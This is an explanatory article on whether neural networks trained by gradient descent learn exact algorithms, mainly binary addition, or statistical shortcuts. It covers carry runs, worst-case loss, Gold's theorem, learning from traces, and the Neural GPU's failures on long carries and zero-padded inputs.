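# Training with random perturbations to learn exact algorithms: whether gradient-trained networks find the rule or a statistical approximation

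## What does it mean to learn an algorithm exactly?

An algorithm is a finite procedure that gives a definite answer for every valid input. For example, a person who knows schoolbook addition can add numbers of any length. Researchers have tried for decades to train neural networks to learn such procedures from examples, such as short sums with their answers. A network has learned the algorithm exactly if the rule it learns is right on every valid input. If that rule matches the algorithm on typical inputs but not on some others, the network has learned a shortcut.

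Ordinary tests can easily miss the difference between an exact algorithm and a statistical approximation. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studied a 2015 network design that can learn binary addition. The trained network got more than 99% of random sums right on numbers much longer than its training examples, even when a single wrong digit made the whole answer count as wrong. Yet it typically failed when a carry had to travel through more than about 20 positions, as when adding 1 to a binary number made of thirty 1s. Random tests rarely include such sums. On random binary inputs, a carry travels k positions with probability $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for k = 20, so even with a hundred places for such a carry to start, fewer than one random sum in ten thousand contains one.

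The failure raises the question of whether gradient training on short sums produces addition itself or a procedure that resembles addition on the inputs people are likely to test. It also raises the practical question of whether random noise during training, or a better choice of examples, can change the outcome.

### One addition by hand

Take 1011 + 0111, which in decimal is 11 + 7. The method goes column by column from the right.

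| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, from the bottom row up, are 10010, or 18 in decimal. Column i holds digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ and receives carry $c_i$, with $c_1 = 0$. The digit written is $(a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 2$, and the next carry $c_{i+1}$ is 1 when $a_i + b_i + c_i \geq 2$ and 0 otherwise.

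A column with two 1s always sends a carry to the next column, a column with two 0s never does, and a column with a single 1 does so only if it receives one. The carry that leaves column 2 therefore travels through columns 3 and 4 and ends in column 5. Such a stretch is called a carry run, and it can be any length. Addition is a good test case because carry runs have no maximum length, yet most digits of a random sum depend on only a few columns to their right. A procedure that uses only the nearest 20 columns will therefore nearly always be correct.

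The full rule needs very little memory. The largest column total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is 11 in binary, so the carry never exceeds 1. Everything to the right of a column affects the rest of the sum only through that one carry. A finite-state machine can therefore apply the rule. Such a machine has finitely many states, and its next state and output depend only on its present state and the symbol it reads. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) defines a finite-state machine with output as a set of states, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a transition function, an output function and a start state. For binary addition, the states are "carry" and "no carry", the input symbols are the four possible digit pairs, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the machine starts in "no carry". One state would be too few, because the pair (0, 0) must yield 0 after no carry and 1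 after a carry.

In binary addition, two carry states and four digit pairs give a table of eight entries. These entries determine sums of every length, because a correct carry into a column gives the correct digit there and the correct carry out. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, uses the same fact for decimal numbers, where the table has 242 entries, counting blanks as symbols. He proves that a network that gets every entry right can add numbers of any length, provided that each step depends only on the current column and its carry.

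The count of two states assumes that the digits arrive in aligned pairs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) instead write the two numbers one after the other in a row of a grid. Their controller, a network that reads one cell at a time and outputs what to write and where to move, must move back and forth between matching digits. Their hand-designed machine for this layout has 11 states.

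### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(t, 0) to each result. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map plus a constant.

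A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. Gradient descent lowers it by small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the average loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where θ stands for all the weights and η sets the size of the step. The natural loss for exactness, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, gives gradient descent nothing to follow, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, and a low value of the substitute need not mean that every answer is right.

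Two network designs matter most for long inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, using the same weights at each step to update an internal state. It resembles a finite-state machine, but its state is a list of real numbers rather than a label, so "carry" may drift gradually into "no carry" over a long run. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel. Each layer uses an operation called attention to compute a weighted mixture of information from other positions for every position. The number of layers stays fixed regardless of input length.

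The training distribution is how likely each input, and each input length, is to be drawn for training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The seed can matter a great deal. When Price and colleagues trained the same network with different seeds, only a fraction of the runs passed 99% accuracy on long inputs.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

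Statistical learning aims at a small loss on average. Write z = (x, y) for an example with input x and answer y, and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on it. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, state the objective as the expected loss over a distribution μ of examples:

$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu}\,[\ell(Z, \theta)].$$

Since μ is unknown, training lowers the average loss over n training examples. For a well-behaved loss and any weights chosen before seeing the examples, this average differs from the expected loss by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, with overwhelming probability. However, this bound gives almost no guarantee about the loss on inputs that μ very rarely produces.

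Exact learning replaces the average over inputs with the worst case:

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x} g(x), \qquad g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell((x, Y), \theta) \mid X = x].$$

Here g(x) is the loss at input x, and the supremum (least upper bound) is over all valid inputs. The expectation in g averages only over the answers Y, because some tasks allow several answers to one input. A sum has a single right answer f(x), so for addition the formula simplifies to the supremum of ℓ((x, f(x)), θ). With the 0-or-1 loss, its value is 0 if the network gets every sum right and 1 if it gets any sum wrong.

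György and colleagues observe that this worst-case loss equals the largest expected loss over all possible input distributions ρ:

$$\sup_{\rho} L_{\rho}(\theta) = L^*(\theta),$$

where $L_\rho$ is the expected loss when the inputs come from ρ and the right answers stay as they were.

Under any ρ, the expected loss is an average of values of g, so it cannot exceed the supremum of g. If ρ places all its probability on a single input x, the expected loss equals g(x), which we can bring as close to the supremum as we like by choosing x.

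An idealised adder that fails only on carry runs longer than 20 has an expected loss below one in ten thousand on random 100-digit binary sums. Its worst-case loss is 1, and its expected loss is also 1 if every problem is to add 1 to the binary number written as thirty 1s.

A low expected loss does not show that a network has learned addition exactly, whatever the training distribution. Any probability distribution over sums of all finite lengths puts less than a millionth of its weight beyond some length, so a network that is right up to that length and wrong on every longer sum has an expected loss below one in a million. An expected loss of exactly zero would show that the network is right on every sum, if the distribution gave every sum some probability, but no finite sample of right answers can establish that the expected loss is zero.

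György and colleagues took the term "exact learning" from Dana Angluin's 1988 work. In her setting, a learner identifies a hidden rule by asking questions. It can ask whether a given input fits the rule, or propose a rule and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. György and colleagues keep her standard of success but apply it to any kind of learner.

### Representation, data and training

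Whether a network learns addition exactly depends on whether any setting of its weights carries out the rule, whether the training examples rule out every other procedure the network could express, and whether training finds the right weights. Zhao similarly distinguishes approximation, generalisation and optimisation, and warns that a theorem about which functions exist in a class of networks does not explain learning.

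Representing an algorithm is often easier than learning it. Classical theorems guarantee that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but they don't cover inputs of unlimited length. For the state-by-state approach, Papazov and colleagues prove a sharper result. Their controller, with an internal state of d numbers, can reproduce any grid machine of d states exactly. But the existence of good weights does not mean that gradient descent will find them. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes this gap between what networks can represent and what they learn, using neural compilation, a technique that writes a known program directly into a network's weights. Conventional training often fails to find such programs even for fairly simple problems.

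The training data may also fit more than one rule. If every training sum has 20 digits or fewer, a procedure that adds correctly up to 20 digits and writes only zeros on anything longer fits them all. More generally, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. When several procedures fit, which one the network learns depends on the training method's implicit bias, meaning its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

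Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analysed a simplified transformer that determines which points in a graph, a network of points joined by links, can reach one another. With L layers, it can handle graphs whose diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between connected points, is at most $3^L$. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the weights towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs with larger diameters pushes them towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has. The same architecture can therefore learn either one, and adding harder examples can make it less likely to learn the exact algorithm.

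*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient training can teach binary addition exactly, with high probability. The proof applies to an ensemble of idealised two-layer networks of infinite width, trained on a dataset built for the purpose. It shows that exact learning by gradient descent is possible in principle, but it is little evidence about what an ordinary network learns from random sums.

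### Where randomness enters

Even plain gradient descent is usually random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are. Researchers can add further disturbance in four places:

- Gradients: random numbers added to the gradient at each training step, known as gradient noise.
- Weights: random changes to the weights themselves, so that the network computes with slightly wrong values.
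- Internal state: random disturbance of the intermediate numbers inside the network, known as state noise; dropout, which sets some of them to zero at random, is a common form.
- Data: random choice of the training inputs and their lengths, or deliberate corruption of some of them.

Noise in the gradients or weights might help by moving training out of a poor solution. Noise in the internal state might help by forcing the network to keep "carry" and "no carry" well apart, since the noise would erase a small difference. Neither kind of noise adds a long carry run to the training set, but a change in the data can, and this can change which procedures fit the examples.

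### Whether exactness is worth the trouble

György and colleagues want exactness because they expect AI systems to reason deductively, and deriving conclusions from rules and facts requires every step to be correct. The developer of a general-purpose system also does not know which inputs it will meet, and so has to care about how it performs on all distributions. György and colleagues see the usual cycle of finding a benchmark where the model does poorly, adding data and retraining as a symptom of pursuing average performance when the real goal is correctness on every input. If a system were flawless, its designers would also not have to decide which failures are acceptable.

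Errors also compound with length. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave leading language models of 2025 random decimal sums of up to 100 digits and found that accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. The models often carried wrongly or failed to carry in borderline columns, where the digits total 9 or 10. These mistakes were largely consistent with each borderline column going wrong independently with probability $p$, so that a sum with $n$ such columns comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 0.001, a sum with 1,000 borderline columns would be right about 37% of the time.

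The main reply is that statistical methods already work and may not need replacing. György and colleagues acknowledge that continued training against more benchmarks might eventually reach exactness, or might remove the embarrassing errors for all practical purposes. Recent results support this view. In Mohsenvand's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Its only errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. That accuracy is enough for anyone adding numbers of ordinary size. The models in that comparison could work through problems at length, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, so the results are not directly comparable.

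György and colleagues argue that rare errors matter more as people give AI systems more freedom to act, since even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums also looked just like its right ones, so a user would have had no warning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that high average scores hid a similar unreliability on questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all four tries at each of four versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models tested, so this is better evidence about reliability in general than about learned rules.

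One could also hand the arithmetic to ordinary software. Bie and colleagues found that letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its addition errors, and the rest occurred when the model skipped the tool or miscopied its result. Software is clearly the sensible choice for addition, and the reason to study neural adders is that the right answer is known for every input. Software helps less with problems posed in everyday language, because a learned component still has to translate them into formal terms. György and colleagues cite a system whose translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones.

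## Can short examples determine the rule at all?

Infinitely many rules agree with addition on any finite set of sums, so the sums can determine the rule only if there is also some limit on the rules the learner considers. Gold's 1967 theorem covers the weakest such limit, where the rule may be any computable function.

### Gold's theorem

In Gold's setting, a learner receives the values of an unknown function in order, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and proposes a program after each. The function can be addition, since one number can encode a pair. The learner identifies the function in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps proposing the same program and that program computes f. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point. Gold proved that no learning algorithm can do this for every computable function.

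A standard proof uses the learner's own guesses to construct a function it cannot identify. Suppose some learner identifies every computable function whose values are 0s and 1s, and we show it a run of zeros. The function that is 0 everywhere is computable, so after enough zeros the learner must propose a program that outputs 0 for the next input. We then make the next value 1, which refutes that program, and return to zeros. The values so far, followed by zeros forever, also form a computable function, so the learner must eventually predict another 0, and we again make the next value 1. Repeating this forever defines a function f. A computer can calculate f by simulating the learner and running its proposed programs (in parallel, because some may never halt). So f is computable, yet the learner proposes a wrong program for it infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

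The theorem concerns learners that must succeed on every computable function, so, as Papazov and colleagues note, it does not rule out learning a particular arithmetic algorithm. For example, a learner that always proposes addition, whatever it sees, trivially identifies addition. Gold also proved that letting the learner choose its own inputs does not make the general problem solvable.

Some smaller classes that contain addition are learnable. Papazov and Flammarion prove that input-output pairs suffice in the limit for classes with a bound on running time, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. The learner can work through a list of programs, each with a cap on its number of steps, and propose the first one that agrees with every value so far. It rejects a wrong program once a value contradicts it and never rejects the right one. Without the caps this method fails, because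 a program that runs forever on some input never gives an answer to check.

Even this result assumes that the learner eventually sees every input, including sums of every length. If training stops at 20 digits, a program that adds correctly up to that length and writes only zeros for longer sums also fits every example. The learner keeps the first program in its list that fits, so the order of the list determines its choice, as implicit bias does in a network.

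### Two comparisons that random examples rarely separate

Training can also miss the deciding inputs when all inputs have the same length. György and colleagues give an example with two ways of comparing numbers. Read a string of 2m random bits as two m-bit numbers, L and R, and consider the rules

$$h_{\geq}(L,R) = 1 \text{ if } L \geq R, \text{ else } 0, \qquad h_{>}(L,R) = 1 \text{ if } L > R, \text{ else } 0.$$

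The rules disagree only when L = R. Of the $2^{2m}$ possible pairs, $2^m$ consist of two equal numbers, so a uniformly random pair distinguishes the rules with probability $2^m / 2^{2m} = 2^{-m}$. For m = 20, that is one pair in 1,048,576.

Suppose that a learner receives n random pairs with labels from one of the two rules, and that no pair consists of equal numbers. The labels are then the same under both rules. Any learner, whatever its design, behaves the same way in both cases, so it can be right in at most one of them. Its failure probabilities on the two rules therefore add up to at least $(1 - 2^{-m})^n$, the probability of drawing no equal pair. On one of the rules it must fail at least half that often. For m = 20 the numbers are:

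| Random examples | Chance of no equal pair | Minimum failure rate on the worse rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 45% |
| 524,288 | 61% | 30% |
| 1,048,576 | 37% | 18% |
| 3,000,000 | 6% | 3% |

The same argument works for any set of candidate rules and any training distribution. Let p be the smallest probability that a random training input separates two different candidates, taken over all pairs. György and colleagues prove that with n < 1/(2p) examples, every learner fails with probability at least 1/4 on at least one candidate. The proof uses the inequality $(1-p)^n \geq 1 - np$, whose right-hand side is at least 1/2 for such n, and half of that is 1/4. For the two comparisons with m = 20, the threshold is $2^{19}$, or 524,288 examples.

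Both rules are simple. Each computes L − R as a weighted sum of the input bits and compares it with a fixed threshold. For rules of this kind, the number of examples a learner needs for a low average error grows only slightly faster than the number of input bits. A learner that confuses the two comparisons already has a very low average error, because it is wrong only on equal pairs, which make up one in a million random pairs. One labelled equal pair would show which rule is correct, but when examples are drawn at random, a learner needs many of them to see one.

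The bound also applies when the candidates are addition and an adder that fails only on carry runs longer than 20. On random 100-digit sums, the two disagree less than once in ten thousand, so the threshold is above 5,000 examples. For an adder that fails only on runs longer than 40, the threshold is more than five billion. But if all the training sums have 20 digits or fewer, addition and the first adder agree on every example, so p is zero and no number of examples is enough to tell them apart.

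### Why symmetry costs examples

The theorem does not identify which rule a given learner will fail on. A learner that answers "at least" regardless of the data never fails when "at least" is the rule, and success on one rule may be enough. György and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, for a specific rule and a symmetric learner.

Let g be a transformation of the training data D, such as flipping every label or reordering the positions of the input. A learner A is symmetric under g if training on transformed data gives the transformed result of training on the original data:

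$$A(gD) = g\,A(D).$$

For a learner with random initial weights, the two sides need only have the same probabilities. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent is symmetric under reordering of its inputs. It is also symmetric under flipping labels if the initial weights in its last layer are as likely to be positive as negative. A transformer distinguishes positions, so it is not symmetric under reordering. But it initially treats all input symbols alike, so it is symmetric under exchanging symbols, and also under flipping labels when there are two possible answers.

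Swapping L and R turns "L is at least R" into "R is at least L", and flipping the label then gives "L is greater than R". This transformation leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so a learner with this symmetry succeeds equally often on both comparisons. With fewer than 524,288 examples, it must fail at least a quarter of the time on one of them, and therefore on both. The argument also applies to transformers, because exchanging the symbols 0 and 1 reverses the order of the two numbers and, with a label flip, also turns "at least" into "greater than".

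For each transformation that changes the rule h, take the probability that h and its transformed version give different outputs on a random input, and let q be the smallest of these probabilities. If the training distribution has the same symmetry as the learner, a learner with fewer than 1/(2q) examples fails to find h with probability at least 1/4. The learner starts with no preference between h and its transformed version, and the examples that could give it one are rare here. A designer can build in a preference, but György and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that has to handle natural language probably needs many symmetries.

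This obstacle matters little for addition. With a fixed number of digits, swapping 0 and 1 in both numbers and in the answer turns a + b into a + b + 1, and any single example distinguishes those two rules. Swapping symbols or positions never turns addition into an adder that fails on long carries, so symmetry does not prevent a learner from preferring addition to that shortcut, but it also gives no reason to expect that preference.

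### Controllers that match every short sum

Papazov and colleagues show that seeing every step of the working, as well as the answers, is not enough for a learner to tell the rules apart when the inputs are short. They constructed two faulty controllers for their grid, one for binary addition and one for binary multiplication. Each takes exactly the same steps as the correct controller for its task on every input within the training lengths.

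The correct addition controller has 11 states. It starts in a single state, which it keeps while moving right across the left-hand number to the plus sign. The faulty version has 14 states because it replaces that one with four, which record whether it has passed zero, one, two or three digits. If it reaches the plus sign, it continues exactly as the correct controller does. If it meets a fourth digit first, it stops.

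On 1111 + 1, both controllers write back the first three 1s unchanged, moving right each time. At the fourth step both write 1, but the correct controller moves right and eventually leaves 10000 on the grid, while the faulty one halts with the original problem still in place. The 14 binary strings of one to three digits, including those with leading zeros, give 196 possible training sums. A learner that studied every step of all 196 could not tell the two controllers apart. Lengthening only the right-hand number would not help, because the faulty controller counts only the digits on the left.

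The multiplication controllers work the same way. The correct one has 32 states. The faulty one adds six states and stops when the left-hand number has a sixth digit. The two are indistinguishable on all inputs of up to five digits.

In both cases the faulty controller has more states than the correct one, so a learner that preferred fewer states would choose the correct one. Papazov and colleagues warn that the number of states may not be the right measure of simplicity for gradient descent. Most of their trained networks with room for the faulty rules still avoided them, for some reason other than the content of the short traces.

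### What the learner reads

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) propose that whether short examples determine a rule depends on what information the learner uses to decide what to do next. Their main example is repeating a string backwards.

A learner can reverse a string by storing each symbol under its position ("position 1", "position 2" and so on) and then looking up the positions in reverse order. If it has trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has not been trained on position 41. Alternatively, the learner can raise a counter by one for each symbol it receives. To answer, it retrieves the most recent symbol received at the counter's current value, lowers the counter by one, and repeats. The counter's value grows with the string, but the learner never sees that value, only the symbol whose stored value matches it.

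He and Wu define a coordinate as a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, a count or a time. They define a coincidence as a quantity that records only whether two things are the same, so it has the same few possible values at every length. The learner's situation is everything that its next action depends on. With two possible symbols, the counter method has eight situations, because the learner is either listening or answering, hears one of two symbols, and finds one of two symbols in memory. All eight occur in strings of length 2, so a string of length 500 adds no new ones.

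Their first theorem has a negative and a positive part:

- A learner that reads a coordinate while it answers has, for every training length N, a twin that behaves identically on all inputs up to N and gives a different answer on some longer one. To construct the twin, change the learner's answers only where the coordinate takes a value that never arises in inputs up to N.
- Suppose that a learner's situation contains nothing but coincidences, the symbol in front of it, and an internal state and memory records that can each take only finitely many values. Then some length $N_{\text{teach}}$ exists such that every learner of this kind that is correct on all inputs up to $N_{\text{teach}}$ is correct on every input that its memory can hold. Finitely many situations allow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails, and $N_{\text{teach}}$ is the greatest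 of these lengths.

Each procedure has its own number N\*, the input length by which every situation that can arise in it has arisen. A learner that matches the procedure's moves, memory writes and answers on all inputs up to length N\* will match them at every length. N\* is 2 for reversal and 9 for binary addition. $N_{\text{teach}}$ is usually larger because the answers alone must rule out every wrong rule in the class.

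He and Wu connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A child who has only ever added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus, yet she later adds larger numbers correctly. Kripke's imagined sceptic argued that nothing finite about the child could settle which operation she was following. He and Wu reply that a finite table of situations can settle it if adding small numbers already uses every entry, because quus would need a state that adding small numbers never reaches.

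The reply depends on the child having no such spare state. A grid controller meets the conditions of the positive part because it never reads its own position, and its next action depends only on its state and the symbol in front of it. But with enough states it can compute quus, since a fixed number of states is enough to check whether a number is below 57. The 14-state addition controller is another such case. He and Wu allow for this by proving that $N_{\text{teach}}$ grows with the number of states. A learner with spare states can count its inputs and change its answers past the count. Their theory therefore requires the controller to be small as well as to ignore coordinates. In their experiments, they built the memory by hand and trained only the controller.

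### Why traces escape Gold's barrier

A trace of a grid controller lists the symbol read, the symbol written and the direction moved at each step, but not the controller's internal state. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) compares the learner to students watching a teacher at a blackboard, who can see where the chalk goes and what the teacher writes but not what the teacher is thinking.

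Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify any computable function in the limit from traces, which is impossible from answers alone. The grid can hold an unlimited amount of working, but the trace shows that working to the learner, so it only has to discover the controller, a finite-state machine. The learner can list all finite-state machines in order of size and propose the first one that reproduces every trace so far. A finite-state machine always responds at once, so testing a candidate against a trace takes a known amount of time. This removes the difficulty behind Gold's theorem, that some candidate programs never return an answer to check. The learner eliminates every machine that behaves wrongly on some valid input when that input's trace arrives.

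Nobody could run this method on a controller of realistic size. A controller with 11 states, four symbols and five possible moves has $(11 \times 4 \times 5)^{44}$ possible tables, or about $10^{103}$. Gradient descent is meant to find the right table without this search, but the theorem does not show that it will succeed.

Traces need not contain much information to help. Related work studies Gold's problem for languages, where the learner sees only strings from an unknown language and must identify it from a list. If the learner guesses a language that contains the correct one, no string will ever contradict the guess. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) adds to each string the steps of a machine that accepts it. For a finite-state machine, these are the states it passes through. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent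 Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) replaces the states with a few colours, one after each symbol. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours always suffice, and two suffice if every language on the list is infinite and recognised by some finite-state machine. The general method chooses colours so that, whenever one language contains another, some string in the smaller one is coloured differently under the two. That string can then refute a guess that is too broad. However, someone who knows the languages on the list has to choose the colours, and the result puts no limit on how many strings the learner will need.

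The main weakness of learning from grid traces is also the amount of data it needs. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no method can learn every grid controller if the number and length of the traces grow only polynomially with the number of states, and that no computable bound on the necessary data exists. Papazov and colleagues note that a polynomial amount of well-chosen data would be enough if the learner could feed the controller any sequence of symbols. On a grid, though, the next symbol depends on where the controller has moved and what it has written, so some combinations of state and symbol may arise only on rare or very long inputs.

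The halting problem explains why no computable bound exists. Two controllers can use spare rows of the grid to run the same program, one step per input symbol, and differ only in what they do if the program halts. Their traces are identical on every input shorter than the program's running time, and no computable function of a program's size limits how long it can run before halting. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts after 47,176,870 steps, so two fairly small controllers can match on every input of up to 47 million symbols. For this class $N_{\text{teach}}$ exists, as He and Wu's argument requires, but there is no general way to calculate it.

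### How short the examples can be

Schoolbook addition is far from this worst case. If the digits arrive in aligned pairs from the right, every input sequence is possible, and a simple argument shows exactly how long the training examples must be to determine the rule.

If a machine with s states reads the same digit pairs as the correct two-state carry machine and agrees with it on all inputs of s + 1 columns, the two machines agree on inputs of every length. We can prove this by putting all s + 2 states in one group, then splitting the group according to how the states respond to inputs of one column, then two columns, and so on. Once an extra column splits no group, longer inputs won't split any either. Each round before that adds at least one group, and s + 2 states can form at most s + 2 groups, so at most s + 1 rounds can produce a split. Inputs of s + 1 columns are therefore enough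 to distinguish any two states that respond differently to some input.

A learner with two states and a fixed starting state has $4^8$ = 65,536 possible tables, because each of the eight entries has two possible digits and two possible next states. The 64 sums of three columns rule out every table that does not compute addition. A machine that is right on all sums of up to 20 columns but wrong on some longer one must have at least 20 states, because it has to keep track of how many columns it has processed.

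Short sums therefore determine addition for a learner whose next step depends only on its state and the current column, and which has fewer states than the longest training sums have columns. The training set must also include sums that rule out each wrong rule such a learner could follow, and a small random sample may miss some of them.

Neural network architectures do not guarantee these conditions. A transformer usually receives information about position, which is a coordinate. A recurrent network does not need this information, but it has an enormous number of possible states. The binary-addition controller of Papazov and colleagues has an internal state of 11 numbers with 32 bits each, which allows up to $2^{352}$ states, or about $10^{106}$. A guarantee based on that count would require training sums with about that many columns. If such a network learns addition from three-digit sums,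 something else must limit the states it effectively uses, such as a bias in gradient descent toward certain solutions or noise that makes spare states hard to use.

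## What did the Neural GPU learn about adding and multiplying?

The Neural GPU, a network design, at first seemed to have learned to add and multiply from only short problems and their answers. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. A year later, Price and colleagues retrained the same design and found simple problems that it got wrong.

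### From input to answer

The Neural GPU works on a grid of cells, each of which holds a list of m numbers. In the main experiments m was 24, the grid was 4 cells wide, and the network had about 30,000 weights. The grid is as long as the input. To add two d-bit numbers, the input is the first number, the plus sign and the second number, with each number's lowest digit first, so it takes up n = 2d + 1 positions.

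1. A lookup table turns each input symbol into a list of 24 numbers. The network writes these lists into the first column of the grid, one symbol per cell, and sets all the other cells to zero.
2. The network updates all the cells at once, computing each cell's new contents from its old contents and those of nearby cells. It repeats this step n times, so longer inputs get more computation.
3. For each cell in the first column, a final matrix computes a score for every possible output symbol. The symbol with the highest score becomes the answer at that position.

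The update in the second step is a convolution with gates. A convolution computes a weighted sum over the 3 × 3 block of cells around each cell, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old contents survives. Write s for the whole grid, ∗ for convolution and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. The new grid is then

$$s' = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(U * (r \odot s) + B\big),$$

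$$u = \sigma(U' * s + B'), \qquad r = \sigma(U'' * s + B'').$$

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. A cell keeps its old value where u is 1 and takes the new one where u is 0. The second gate, r, controls how much of the old contents goes into computing the new value. Training adjusts the weights U, U′, U″, B, B′ and B″. Each of the n steps applies two such updates in turn, with separate weights.

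The Neural GPU closely resembles a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have finitely many possible states and all change at once by the same local rule. It differs mainly in having gates and using real numbers instead of discrete states. Kaiser and Sutskever used the resemblance to argue that the network could in principle multiply, because a known cellular automaton multiplies two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

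In n steps, a carry could also cross the whole input several times, because information can move four cells per step. It can move two cells per update, since a cell's r depends on its neighbours and the outer convolution then uses the neighbours' values of r. The network also receives no position numbers, so it lacks the most obvious way to treat column 21 differently from column 20. But its cells hold real numbers, so they have plenty of capacity for the spare states that let a wrong rule fit every short example.

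### The results of 2015

Kaiser and Sutskever generated 10,000 random training examples for each length up to 20 bits. They trained the network on progressively longer numbers, with gradient noise and dropout. They also started it with six sets of weights, which it used in rotation from step to step, and gradually merged them into one. Without the extra sets of weights, the network had trouble fitting even the training examples for multiplication.

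For comparison, they trained two recurrent networks on addition. One, by Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov, had a stack as extra memory. The other was an LSTM, a network with gates, with attention over the input. The scores below are exact-match accuracy, the share of test sums on which every output bit was correct.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Network with stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
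| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On multiplication the Neural GPU again scored 100% at every length up to 2,000 bits, while the LSTM scored 0% even at 20 bits, the training length. Some networks learned to add 200-bit numbers well from only 100 examples of each training length, about 2,000 in all, but none learned to multiply from that little data.

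These scores come from the best of many runs. For each task, Kaiser and Sutskever tried every combination of three values for six training settings, for a total of $3^6 = 729$ runs, each with its own seed. They also used 729 seeds for the network with a stack. Many Neural GPUs worked on 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers, but usually only a few of the 729 handled 2,000 bits without error.

A good fit to the training data did not predict which runs would succeed on longer inputs. Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs on 13 tasks with about 15 seeds each and counted the runs with less than 1% error. With 24 numbers per cell, 70% of runs met this threshold on the training data and 41% on longer inputs. With 256 numbers per cell, every run met it on the training data, but only 53% did on longer inputs. Nearly half of the large networks had learned a procedure that fit the short examples but failed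 on longer ones, even random ones.

### Simple problems with wrong answers

Runs that passed random tests could still fail on long carries. Some binary adders broke down on carries of more than about 20 positions, and Price and colleagues found that most decimal adders became unreliable after about 6. Including sums with long carries in the training data did not solve the problem, because a 20-digit sum cannot contain a 30-digit carry.

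Some networks that multiplied long numbers well failed on single digits padded with zeros. One network got more than 99% of random 100-digit decimal products right and correctly multiplied 2 by 2. When Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, which leaves the problem unchanged, the network produced a block of stray digits where the answer should have had only zeros. It got 3 × 5 right with the same padding. Another randomly chosen network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits. Random tests would almost certainly miss these failures, since the chance that a random 100-digit number starts with 99 zeros is $10^{-99}$.

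The padding failures differed from seed to seed, so averaging the outputs of several networks could remove them. Kaiser and Sutskever had also found that averages of five networks almost always generalised perfectly on binary tasks. But averaging does not help when every network makes the same kind of mistake, and all the networks Price and colleagues examined failed on problems with long enough carries.

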